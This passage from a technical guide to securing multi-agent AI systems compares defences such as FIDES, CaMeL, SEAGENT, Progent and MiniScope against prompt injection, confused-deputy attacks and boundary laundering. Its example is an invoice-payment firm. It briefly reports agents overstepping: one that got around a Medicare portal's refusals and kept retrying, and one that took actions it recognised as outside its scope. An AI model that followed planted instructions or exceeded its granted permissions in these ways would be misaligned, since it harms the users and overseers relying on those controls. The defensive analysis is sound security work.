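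For example, a user might ask FIDES to check three emails and add any meeting they request to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and outputs yes or no for whether they contain a request. The planner reads that one-bit answer and, if it is yes, has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable. The planner then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. CaMeL would have to write both branches beforehand.

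On AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, excluding cases that the researchers considered benign or that the benchmark had misjudged. However, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, and a real deployer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. They also did not test constrained decoding, so the results are not evidence for typed fields.

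### SEAGENT

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation in terms of the user's request. For a request *q*, let *T_q* be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it, including messages between agents and the arguments of every tool call. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ ∉ *T_q*, even if it has permission for that action. For example, if the request is to process the €4,200 invoice, drafting a payment for €4,300 is an escalation.

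This is close to a component's scope, and just as hard to write down. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T_q* is often unknown in advance. And if a request can be fulfilled in two equally short ways, no single minimal set exists. Their system, SEAGENT, therefore looks for routes through a system that usually indicate an escalation, instead of calculating *T_q*.

In the main demonstration, a user installed a third-party web-browsing agent with hidden instructions to request that the front door be open before each search. The framework broadcast the request to all agents, and the smart-lock agent unlocked the door. This was a confused deputy attack, because the browsing agent had no access to the lock and relied on the smart-lock agent's access instead.

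SEAGENT keeps a graph of each round of work, with a node for every user, agent, tool and database and an arrow wherever information passes between them. The deployer labels the agents, tools and databases beforehand, for instance marking the browsing agent as unverified and the lock as highly sensitive. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool rated above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. The path from the browsing agent through the lock agent to the lock matched this rule, so SEAGENT refused the action.

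SEAGENT labels whole components, which makes it easier to set up but less precise than CaMeL and FIDES, which label individual values. Another of SEAGENT's standard rules stops unfiltered external information from triggering a sensitive change, which could block every payment that starts with an emailed invoice. The firm would need a more specific exception for payments that pass through the matching program. Because SEAGENT uses the first rule that applies, the firm would also have to make sure the exception did not cover a second route that bypasses that program.

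If no rule matches, SEAGENT allows the action, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents overstep only when an adversary prompts them. The agent that got around the Medicare portal's refusals would count as escalating under their definition, but SEAGENT is not designed to handle that kind of failure.

### Results and their cost

The four designs have no common test. The figures below come from different benchmarks and models, so they do not rank the systems:

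| Design | Benchmark and models | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden variables only, without policies (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | None | 38–57%, depending on the type of task, compared with 70–99% unprotected |
| CaMeL with policies (Garby and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking tasks; GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 | None in the runs that finished | 37.5% with each model, compared with 66.7% and 70.8% without policies |
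| FIDES with policies (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | None | 41–59%, compared with 70–99% unprotected |
| SEAGENT (Ji and colleagues) | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for tasks; o1 helped to label API-Bank's tools | None, compared with 39.1% unprotected | 68–75%, compared with 63–79% unprotected |

SEAGENT appears to reduce an agent's usefulness very little, but Ji and colleagues measured its security and its usefulness on different benchmarks. On API-Bank, SEAGENT wrongly blocked no tasks that used one or two tools and two tasks (5.13%) that used three or more. The low number of wrongly blocked tasks may mean that API-Bank has fewer tasks in which outside text must lead to a sensitive action. In a second test, average correctness was 68.3% with SEAGENT's memory component on and 73.0% for the unprotected agent.

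There is less evidence for several agents working together. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputy attacks, so the smart-lock case is a single demonstration. They also ran SEAGENT on travel and mortgage tasks with five to nine agents, where it completed slightly more than the unprotected system. These results measure the overhead of SEAGENT's machinery but not the effect of its rules, because labelling and policy enforcement were switched off.

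The FIDES figures are a poor guide to models sold now because they come from GPT-4o and o1, which date from 2024. Even switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. The most recent figures are from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tested five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, though newer versions of both are already available. They ran CaMeL, without policies, on every agent in a multi-agent system. This lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models.

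Those two models also resisted most attacks without added defenses. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. However, the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large red-teaming exercise in which attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. For an action as consequential as a bank transfer, the firm should still use labels rather than rely on the model's resistance alone.

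### Labels that spread too far

Labelling data cautiously tends to make everything untrusted. Once an agent has read one outside message, its next answer is untrusted, and so is anything that depends on that answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this can make agents unusable unless designers find safe rules for relaxing labels.

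Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent that tracked labels but did not hide data in variables. When they turned the policies on, its completion rate for Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20%.

FIDES hides data to avoid this, but its labels can still be too broad. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested it on 140 scenarios in which untrusted content had not influenced the final action, and FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of them. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted data affected the agent's choice of steps without appearing in the result. The paper presents a rival system and uses its own test set, so the exact rates may be biased in that system's favor. The misses are consistent with the design of FIDES, though. Costa and colleagues chose not to track this indirect influence because doing so would block too much legitimate work.

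The invoice firm can limit the spread by starting the Planner fresh for each invoice and giving it references to values instead of the text. One supplier's invoice then cannot affect how the Planner treats the next one.

### Free text and endorsement

The firm can check an amount against a purchase order, but it has no list of acceptable covering notes to check a note against. A note might read "Please deliver the next order to our new warehouse". A model that judges whether the note is safe has to read it, so the note might mislead that model too. Quarantine helps only in part. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still cause a quarantined model to return an empty summary, although it could not make the agent send the summary to somebody else.

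The safest approach is to treat free text as untrusted and keep it out of decisions. The firm can show the note to an employee, clearly marked as the supplier's words, and process the payment using only the checked fields.

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planning model can endorse particular uses of untrusted data in its program before reading any of that data. With Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, compared with 30 without the ability to endorse. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with that ability and 26 without it. Randori also did much better than CaMeL with policies, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

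### Correct labels on false content

Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The task was to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori had endorsed the file because the user's task required it. Without endorsement the attack failed, but a legitimate request of the same kind would also fail.

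The labels were accurate throughout. They recorded that the payment details came from the file, but they could not show that the file was false. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's creators had seen the same attack in their own tests and considered it outside the system's scope.

A trusted label records a decision to rely on a source. If a buyer at the firm enters a false purchase order and an accomplice sends a matching invoice, the amount passes its check and the firm pays. Separating the duties of ordering and approving protects against this, and labels cannot replace that separation.

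Accidental errors can also pass. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a similar machine or period when they could not find the data requested. The requesting agent sometimes carried on without detecting the substitution. If the Records agent returned March's purchase order instead of April's, the label would be correct and the amount might match. The matching program should therefore compare the order number and supplier as well as the total.

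### Labels that a vendor drops

A label protects data only while the software handling the data keeps the label attached. The label is usually lost when one vendor's agent sends a plain text message to another vendor's agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even if every agent runs CaMeL. They asked an orchestrator to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. A second, the notification agent, could send Slack messages and emails. The first agent and the orchestrator treated the database's contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to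 an outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents that includes a source of untrusted data, if each agent can use the result of one call in the next. Checking each vendor's agent separately would not reveal it.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and labelled data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases when each agent ran CaMeL separately and in none with multi-CaMeL. The protocol lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to create CaMeL, but the finding is unfavourable to the original design.

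Multi-CaMeL works only if both agents support it, and the firm cannot install it inside vendor C's platform. The firm can still keep the labels in its own software and assume that data loses them when it passes through the platform's Records agent. The firm then gives anything the agent returns the combined label of everything the firm sent to the agent and everything the agent read. Before sending data, the firm also has to count vendor C among the data's readers, because a confidentiality label cannot control what happens on vendor C's server.

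The firm can prevent any vendor's model from replacing the most sensitive value, the supplier's bank account number, in a payment. The Payment agent's draft gives only the supplier's identification number, and an ordinary program fetches the account number from the supplier's record and inserts it, so no model handles it on its way to the payment.

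## Setting and enforcing permissions for each task

The €4,200 invoice needs one draft payment, for one supplier and one amount, but the Payment agent's role allows drafts for any supplier and any amount. A role describes a whole job, and the permissions a particular request needs become clear only once someone makes it.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The policy for this task, which nobody could have written before the request arrived, should let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but reach nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session.

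The user may then ask the same agent to summarise issue 745, a task that no longer requires the comment box. The system could erase the agent's context and work out a new policy from the new request. That is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the context stays, the system has to set new permissions while text from strangers may be influencing the model.

### Four ways to set permissions

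Fixed roles are the easiest to review because an auditor can read them before the system starts and nothing that arrives later can change them. But they leave the agent with permissions it isn't using. Noyan objects in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every credential its role might need, for every task. Withholding the credentials a task doesn't need prevents even a very capable agent from misusing them.

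Attribute rules narrow a role by testing facts about each request, such as a draft's currency and amount. Ordinary software can evaluate these rules, but they treat all requests that meet their conditions alike. Under a €10,000 limit, a planted instruction could still produce a €9,000 draft for a real supplier that the firm doesn't owe anything.

A grant created for one task can name the exact operation and its arguments, which OAuth's scopes (named permissions) usually cannot do. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope permits a kind of action, such as starting a transfer, and that finer scopes don't help if the right recipient depends on the task. The paper's system, PAuth, derives the permitted operations from the user's request and checks each call against them. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo and on a separate agent deployment, PAuth completed every legitimate task and blocked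 every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may result in a request for a broader grant than the user intended.

For repetitive work such as invoices, an ordinary program can fill in a task grant from the firm's records. Open-ended work has no template, but a model can draft a policy in seconds for a request nobody foresaw. Because the draft may be bad, it helps to settle the policy before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), does this. Before any project files or tool results are available, the program that hosts the agent validates a prediction of what the task will need and makes it the upper limit on permissions for the whole task.

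The four methods work best together. The firm can use the role to set the maximum permissions, attribute rules for limits that apply to all payments, and a task grant for each invoice. It needs model-drafted policies only for work that its own programs cannot describe.

### The intersection rule

A system that combines several sources of permission needs a way to resolve disagreements between them. The intersection rule allows an action only if the user, the agent and the current task all permit it. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the sets of actions that each permits, the system may allow only *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*. (*T* is the deployer's best approximation of *T_q*, the minimal set of actions for a request.)

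*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an access relation *R*, a set of pairs in which (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R* means that *x* may access or influence *y*. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, so (user, database) ∉ *R*, but the agent does administrative work there, so (agent, database) ∈ *R*. An agent that runs the query is a confused deputy, and a system that checks only the agent's access will allow the query.

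The task enters through a function *H_a*, which equals 1 if an action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. With these parts, the intersection rule for an action on a resource *r* becomes:

allow ⟺ (user, *r*) ∈ *R* and (agent, *r*) ∈ *R* and *H_a* = 1

Software can look up the first two conditions. The third is an ideal that real systems only approximate, using formal rules or a model as judge.

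Siu and colleagues' full definition is looser in that it accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task. In another of their examples, a shopping agent gets an instruction from a recipe website about which payment card to use. They class this as a violation, but the definition's condition on sources would allow it because paying serves the task. A deployer should therefore require the user's permission for the card as well as the purchase.

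In the invoice system, suppose the task is started by a clerk who may request payments for the Irish subsidiary. A draft payment for the German subsidiary fails because the clerk has no authority there. An email telling the supplier that payment is coming fails because the Payment agent may not send mail, although the clerk could. A draft payment to a different Irish supplier is within both the clerk's and the agent's permissions, but it fails because the task doesn't cover that supplier. If an invoice arrives at night and starts the process, the firm must not treat the sender as the user. It should give the overnight run its own identity and limits.

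Checking the user's permissions does not always keep an agent within its task. In AppOmni's test of ServiceNow, an administrator started the agents, so that check would have allowed everything they did. Only a check against the task, which was to categorise a ticket, could have blocked them from copying another ticket's contents.

The rule can also block legitimate actions. Tymshare's customers had no right to write to the statistics file, but the compiler was supposed to write to it while working for them. A strict intersection of their permissions would have prevented this. The remedy is to treat such housekeeping as a separate task that the program performs under its own authority, with a fixed destination that the user cannot choose.

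### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a task's permissions into rules that software can check without a model. Each rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. A condition can require an exact value, set a numerical limit, test whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule matches. The rules use JSON Schema, a standard format for describing structured data, which models can already write.

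In the main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. A model drafts the first policy from that request alone, and the policy permits only a search for the email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model allows posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

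The danger lies in letting a model revise the policy after it has read untrusted text. Progent first has the model decide whether an update is needed without showing it the latest tool result. If the model then proposes a new policy *P′*, a solver compares it with the current policy *P*. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that *P* allows. The new policy takes effect automatically only if:

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

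The solver must prove that an update adds no permissions for all possible arguments, instead of testing samples. Otherwise, the update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes nine permissions and adds one. This means the agent's permissions can't grow without somebody's consent.

This guarantee does not stop an attacker from narrowing the policy to their own advantage. If the current policy allows Slack messages to anyone, a poisoned tool result might cause the model to restrict them to the attacker. Progent would apply this change automatically because it adds no new permissions, even though it blocks every legitimate recipient and still allows messages to the attacker.

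Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, automatically approving every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. When the initial policy was never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

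On a second benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it. The researchers used one policy for the whole system because all the agents served one user. A deployer using several vendors' models would more often need a policy for each agent. Progent supports this, but the researchers did not test it in this experiment.

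*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct policies, which people find hard to write, and for ignoring attacks that affect only an agent's text. It also warns that a malicious tool result may trigger an update that loosens the policy. The solver detects such an update, but someone still has to refuse it.

### MiniScope

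*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) avoids policy-writing by using OAuth scopes, which are permissions that services already publish. Each scope grants access to a set of a service's methods. MiniScope places scope *s₁* below *s₂* in a hierarchy if *s₂* grants access to every method that *s₁* does. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, for example, the scope for reading events grants access to fewer methods than the scope for reading public events.

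When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x_v*, where *x_v* is 1 if the grant includes scope *v* and 0 if not

For each planned call, the grant must include at least one scope that permits it, and the grant as a whole should open as few methods as possible. Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately can open more methods than necessary. Suppose one call's smallest scope opens five methods, another's opens six different ones, and a third scope opens nine methods, including those both calls use. Choosing separately would open 11 methods, while the third scope alone would open nine.

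MiniScope asks the user to approve any permissions the agent does not already have. The user can grant them once, for the session, or permanently. The agent receives a session token instead of the user's real credentials. A checker intercepts each call, compares it with the approved permissions, and attaches the real credentials only if the call is allowed. If a planted email leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the user sees an unexpected request for full access to the mailbox.

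Zhu and colleagues used model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, to compare the solver with models that had to choose the scopes themselves. Three commercial models found the least permissive sufficient grant in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices opened 12% more methods than necessary on average, while Qwen3-30B's opened more than twice as many. MiniScope increased running time by 1–6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the simulated user had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious that user was.

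The solver also found excess permissions in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector only let ChatGPT read messages, but it requested permission to change and delete them. The vendors may have fixed these problems since December 2025.

Progent can restrict a call's arguments, while MiniScope sets permissions only at the level of scopes. If a scope permits drafting payments, MiniScope would allow a draft for the wrong supplier. Zhu and colleagues accept this to spare users a stream of detailed questions. They measured permissions, delay and user effort but not how many attacks succeeded, and they left systems with several agents to future work.

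A more basic difficulty is that a task may have no single smallest grant of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that allow each operation. About 30% of the tasks Xu built for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had two or more minimal grants, none of which contained another. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates may differ from those for tasks agents perform in practice.

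Reading a project's metadata in Google's BigQuery database requires either a scope that allows 286 methods, some of which write data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 methods across many more services. The better choice depends on whether the deployer worries more about altered data or exposed data. MiniScope's cost function counts methods, so it would select the first. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Leaving the choice to a model is less safe. When Xu offered six frontier models a mixture of grants, 22.1% of their choices were no better than another option on any of four risk measures, though most of those choices were still minimal grants.

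### A complete rule for the draft payment

After the matching program has checked the €4,200 invoice against its purchase order, the firm could issue this rule. The notation extends Progent's, and all the values are illustrative:

```
allow draft_payment
  for    user  = clerk-07
         agent = payment-agent
  when   supplier_id    == "S-1182"
     and purchase_order == "PO-7731"
     and invoice_number == "INV-2093"
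     and currency       == "EUR"
     and amount         == 4200.00
  limit  one draft, within 15 minutes
  else   refuse, record the request, stop the task
         and notify accounts staff
```

An ordinary program fills in the values, so the Payment agent cannot influence the rule that governs it. The draft contains no bank account because another program adds it later from the supplier's record.

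The limit of one draft is necessary because Progent's conditions apply to a single call, so without the limit the agent could submit the same correct draft ten times. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) handles repetition with ScopeGate, a control that refuses any sensitive call without a trusted idempotency key, which is a reference that lets software detect a repeated request.

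The fallback differs from Progent's default, which returns the reason a call failed and prompts the agent to try other tools or arguments. The default helps an agent recover from an honest mistake. But the agent that got into the Medicare portal also kept trying after a refusal, and the firm has no reason to want a second attempt at a payment that doesn't match its purchase order.

The firm should add a permanent ceiling on all payments in case the matching program goes wrong. A safe rule accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling. An early version of ScopeGate instead checked whether the amount was too large, and it let through "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", because that comparison came out false.

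### Where the check runs

The same rule can be strong or useless depending on where the system applies it. Each place gives the check different information and leaves different ways around it:

| Place | What a check there can examine | What bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The task and everything the model has read | Planted text, or the model's own decision to go ahead |
| In the agent framework | The tool's name, its arguments and the task | Tools that run outside the framework; commands that start other programs |
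| At a tool gateway | Every call that passes through, from any vendor's agent | Built-in tools and direct connections to a service |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | A harmful request to a permitted service; anything on a vendor's own machines |
| At the resource | Every request that reaches it, by any route | A stronger credential; misuse that only someone who knew the task could recognise |

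A model can disregard a rule in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised that an action was outside its scope and took it anyway. In a benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, planted instructions led 15 flagship models to attempt an unauthorised call in 18.9% of trials on average, and 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. A firm might choose the cheaper models for high-volume work such as processing invoices.

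Agent frameworks can enforce a rule in code, but three that Mellafe Zuvic examined do not, by default, check whether the values in a particular call are authorised. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, and developers can add a check on the values to any of them. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant account, LangChain carried out a request to send payouts to an attacker's account because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. ScopeGate refused the same request because the account was not on its list.

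Command-line tools are harder to check in the framework. The coding toolkit CapScope runs on lets a program block a tool call before it starts, but one of the toolkit's four built-in tools runs any command, and the check can examine only the command's text. The operating system can restrict the files and connections the command actually uses, as Jing's sandbox did.

The operating system has little information about what a request means. It can limit the Payment agent to the accounting platform's address but usually cannot distinguish a €4,200 draft from one for €42,000. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same problem with browser agents, where a policy about clicks and keystrokes would make no sense. They point to the ceLLMate system, which instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, since these show what a click will do.

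A gateway suits a system with several vendors because one set of rules can cover all their agents. It works only if the agents can't reach their tools any other way. For example, Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools, but it then doesn't cover tools built into the agent. The firm should therefore keep the accounting platform's credentials in the gateway and give the agents none.

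The firm cannot do even this for the Records agent, which runs inside vendor C's platform. The firm controls neither the framework nor the operating system there, so the platform's own permissions are the only check on what the agent does inside it. For the Payment agent, the firm can apply the full rule at the gateway and also have the accounting platform restrict the account to drafting, so that the agent still cannot release money if the gateway fails.

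### Decisions that go out of date

Checking every call takes time, so developers may be tempted to reuse an earlier approval, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. For agents, Siu and colleagues argue that a system must verify security at every step, because each step changes the context on which the decision depends. An agent that was safe to trust with a mailbox may have read a planted instruction five minutes later. An approval stored under the tool's name alone would also cover the next call with a different supplier.

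Checking each call does not remove a permission that is no longer needed. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over a grant's lifetime. MiniScope, for example, checks each call, but a user who selects "Always allow" creates a permission that later sessions inherit. Its solver keeps existing permissions fixed and considers only additions, so an early broad grant stays broad unless the user revokes it.

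Mellafe Zuvic recommends fixing the policy for the whole conversation so that an attacker cannot change it between the check and the action. At the invoice firm, however, a fixed supplier list would still include a supplier that staff suspended while the Payment agent was working. The firm could apply removals immediately and hold additions until the next task.

### Three layers on AWS

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, spreads permissions over several identities, which fit the intersection rule fairly well. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* places broad limits on the service identity that the agent runs under, limits for each operation on the transaction, and limits for the person on the user identity. If the firm ran its Payment agent on AWS, it could configure them like this:

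| Layer | Limit for the Payment agent | How the firm sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Service identity | May call the draft-payment function; may never call the release function or edit permissions | A role, with a permission boundary as its maximum |
| Transaction | May use that function only for invoice INV-2093, for 15 minutes | Temporary credentials with a session policy and a tag for the invoice |
| User identity | May draft only for subsidiaries that clerk-07 handles | A token for the clerk, which the accounting platform checks |

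The permission boundary protects against changes to the role. If an administrator, or a misled agent, later attached a policy allowing the role to release payments, the boundary would still block them. The temporary credentials limit the harm from theft, although they last longer than the work. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, so if the draft takes two minutes, even the shortest session leaves 13 minutes in which a thief could use the credentials. The one-draft limit restricts what the thief could do in that time.

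AWS's standard conditions can restrict the region, time, network and tagged resources, but not the amount of a payment, so the draft-payment function still has to apply the full rule.

AWS also offers a tool that proposes permissions based on logs of what an agent has used. This is a good way to find unneeded permissions. But if an agent has been overstepping, its log includes access it shouldn't have had, and a month's log may omit a year-end task. A reviewer should therefore compare the proposal with the agent's job. AWS warns against adding permissions whenever an agent gets an access error without first checking whether the attempt was legitimate.

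### Who should judge a request

All these controls assume that someone can state in advance what a request may do. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) doubt that fixed rules can do this well, and want access control to become part of the agent's reasoning. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a sensitive financial report. A rule that only allows or refuses would give the analyst either everything or nothing. An agent that took into account the relationship, the setting and the purpose could give the manager the full figures and the analyst an overview without client names.

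This is an advantage for requests about information, where the right answer is often partial. But the paper is a position paper with no experiments. Li, Huang and colleagues also concede that the agent's main model is open to prompt injection and should not be responsible for its own security, which is a reason to distrust their headline idea. They propose a separate reasoning engine, partly insulated from the main model, that combines a model's ability to interpret context with formal rules. They prefer to embed this engine deeply in the agent for speed, although they acknowledge that a separate module would be easier to audit.

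Christodorescu and colleagues explain why a model is a weak judge of which requests to allow. Security engineers try to base a system's guarantees on a small trusted part that always behaves the same way. A model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a real attacker can learn from each failure. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a model. They don't claim that conventional rules solve the problem either, because somebody still has to derive the policy from a vague request. They propose research that includes having models predict policies in languages that software can analyse.

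Mellafe Zuvic takes the strictest position, that no model may take part in the decision and no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, the text that corrupted the request could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. This approach works whatever caused the bad request, including a backdoor trained into the model. In testing, Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, refused all 48 prepared evasions once the "NaN" error had been fixed. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. The tests were small, and Mellafe Zuvic designed both the tests and the control.

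Taken literally, the strict standard would exclude the rule for the €4,200 invoice, because the Reader is a model and supplied the invoice number. The matching program limits the damage by checking that number and taking the amount from the purchase order. The standard is even harder to meet for open-ended work, where nobody can list the permitted values beforehand.

The experiments favour letting models propose permissions but not enforce them. Models left to choose their own tools often pick more powerful ones than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time, and MiniScope's comparison found similar excess. Yet policies a model drafted for Progent stopped most attacks, because the model wrote the initial policy from the user's request alone and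 ordinary software enforced it. Progent's results do not support letting a model approve expansions of its own permissions, since the only configuration that stopped every attack had a person review them.

The invoice firm does not need a model's judgement about payments, because the correct values are in its records. It could use that judgement for the problem that Li, Huang and colleagues describe. If an employee asks what the firm spends on suppliers, software can first remove the records the employee may not see, and a model can then decide how much detail from the rest to include.

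## Passing authority from one vendor's component to another's

The rule for the €4,200 draft names a clerk and the Payment agent, but the two never interact directly. The clerk gives the day's work to vendor B's Planner, which passes each job on. The firm's gateway therefore needs evidence that the clerk authorised each request it receives and that no component added to her authorisation.

A component delegates when it passes some of its authority to another component for a task. If the Planner forwards the credential it received, the next component gets all of the Planner's authority. A safer system uses attenuation, which means narrowing the authority at every handover so that it can never grow.

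### From €50,000 to one draft

In the illustrative invoice system, clerk-07 signs in each morning and authorises the Planner to arrange draft payments for that day's invoices, up to €50,000 in total. An ordinary program, the firm's token service, records this as the day's grant and gives the Planner a token for it. (In OAuth terms, the token service is an authorisation server.)

Once the matching program has checked invoice INV-2093, the Planner asks the token service for a narrower token for the Payment agent. This token allows the agent to draft one payment of up to €4,200 to supplier S-1182 within 10 minutes. The token service issues it only if the request fits both the day's grant and the matched invoice, so a misled Planner cannot get a token for a supplier whose invoice has not passed the check.

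The Payment agent then sends the token to the gateway with its request:

| Field | Content | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The firm's token service | The token has that service's signature |
| Subject (`sub`) | clerk-07 | The clerk may request payments for this subsidiary |
| Actor (`act`) | The Payment agent, and before it the Planner | The Payment agent's role includes drafting |
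| Audience (`aud`) | The payment gateway | The token is for this gateway |
| Confirmation key (`cnf`) | A fingerprint of the Payment agent's public key | The sender can sign with the matching private key |
| Permitted action (`authorization_details`) | Draft one payment to S-1182, in euros, of at most 4,200.00 | The request is within every limit |
| Start and expiry (`iat`, `exp`) | 09:14 and 09:24 | The time is between the two |
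| Token ID (`jti`) | T-0093 | The agent has not already used this token for a draft |
| Parent (no standard field) | The day's grant, G-1007 | The firm has not revoked the grant |

If every check passes, the gateway applies the stricter rule for this invoice, which requires an amount of exactly €4,200. It then sends the draft to the accounting platform with a separate credential that the agents never hold. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity software for agents, proposes a token with many of the same fields, but the project's software does not issue such a token yet.

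Only a program with a record of all the drafts can enforce the €50,000 limit, so the token service has to keep a running total of their amounts. Comparing each new token with the day's grant would stop a single draft for €60,000, but it would allow twelve drafts of €4,200, which come to €50,400, because each one is well within the grant.

The Planner's own token should also be limited to requesting narrower tokens. If the gateway accepted the day's grant directly, a misled Planner could submit drafts without the Payment agent.

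### Recording on whose behalf an agent acts

OAuth token exchange lets a component trade one token for another at the authorisation server. The new token can name the clerk as its subject and list each agent that passed the work along. Without this record, the log may show only that a service account drafted a payment. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that investigators can't tell from such a log who authorised the access or why anyone needed it.

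However, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor field in the standard record lists the agents but not the limits that applied at each step. A service can see the final permissions but cannot tell whether an agent in the middle widened them. Also, only the authorisation server writes the field, so the Planner leaves no independent evidence that it asked for the delegation.

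Their draft standard adds a record for each handover, signed by the authorisation server and optionally by the delegating agent. The agent's signature could help settle a later dispute between the firm and vendor B over whether the Planner had requested a payment. It would prove that a program with the Planner's key made the request, but not that the Planner had interpreted its task correctly or that nobody had given it misleading input.

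Token exchange also requires a call to the authorisation server at every handover. If the server is down, nobody can delegate anything.

### Making a stolen token hard to use

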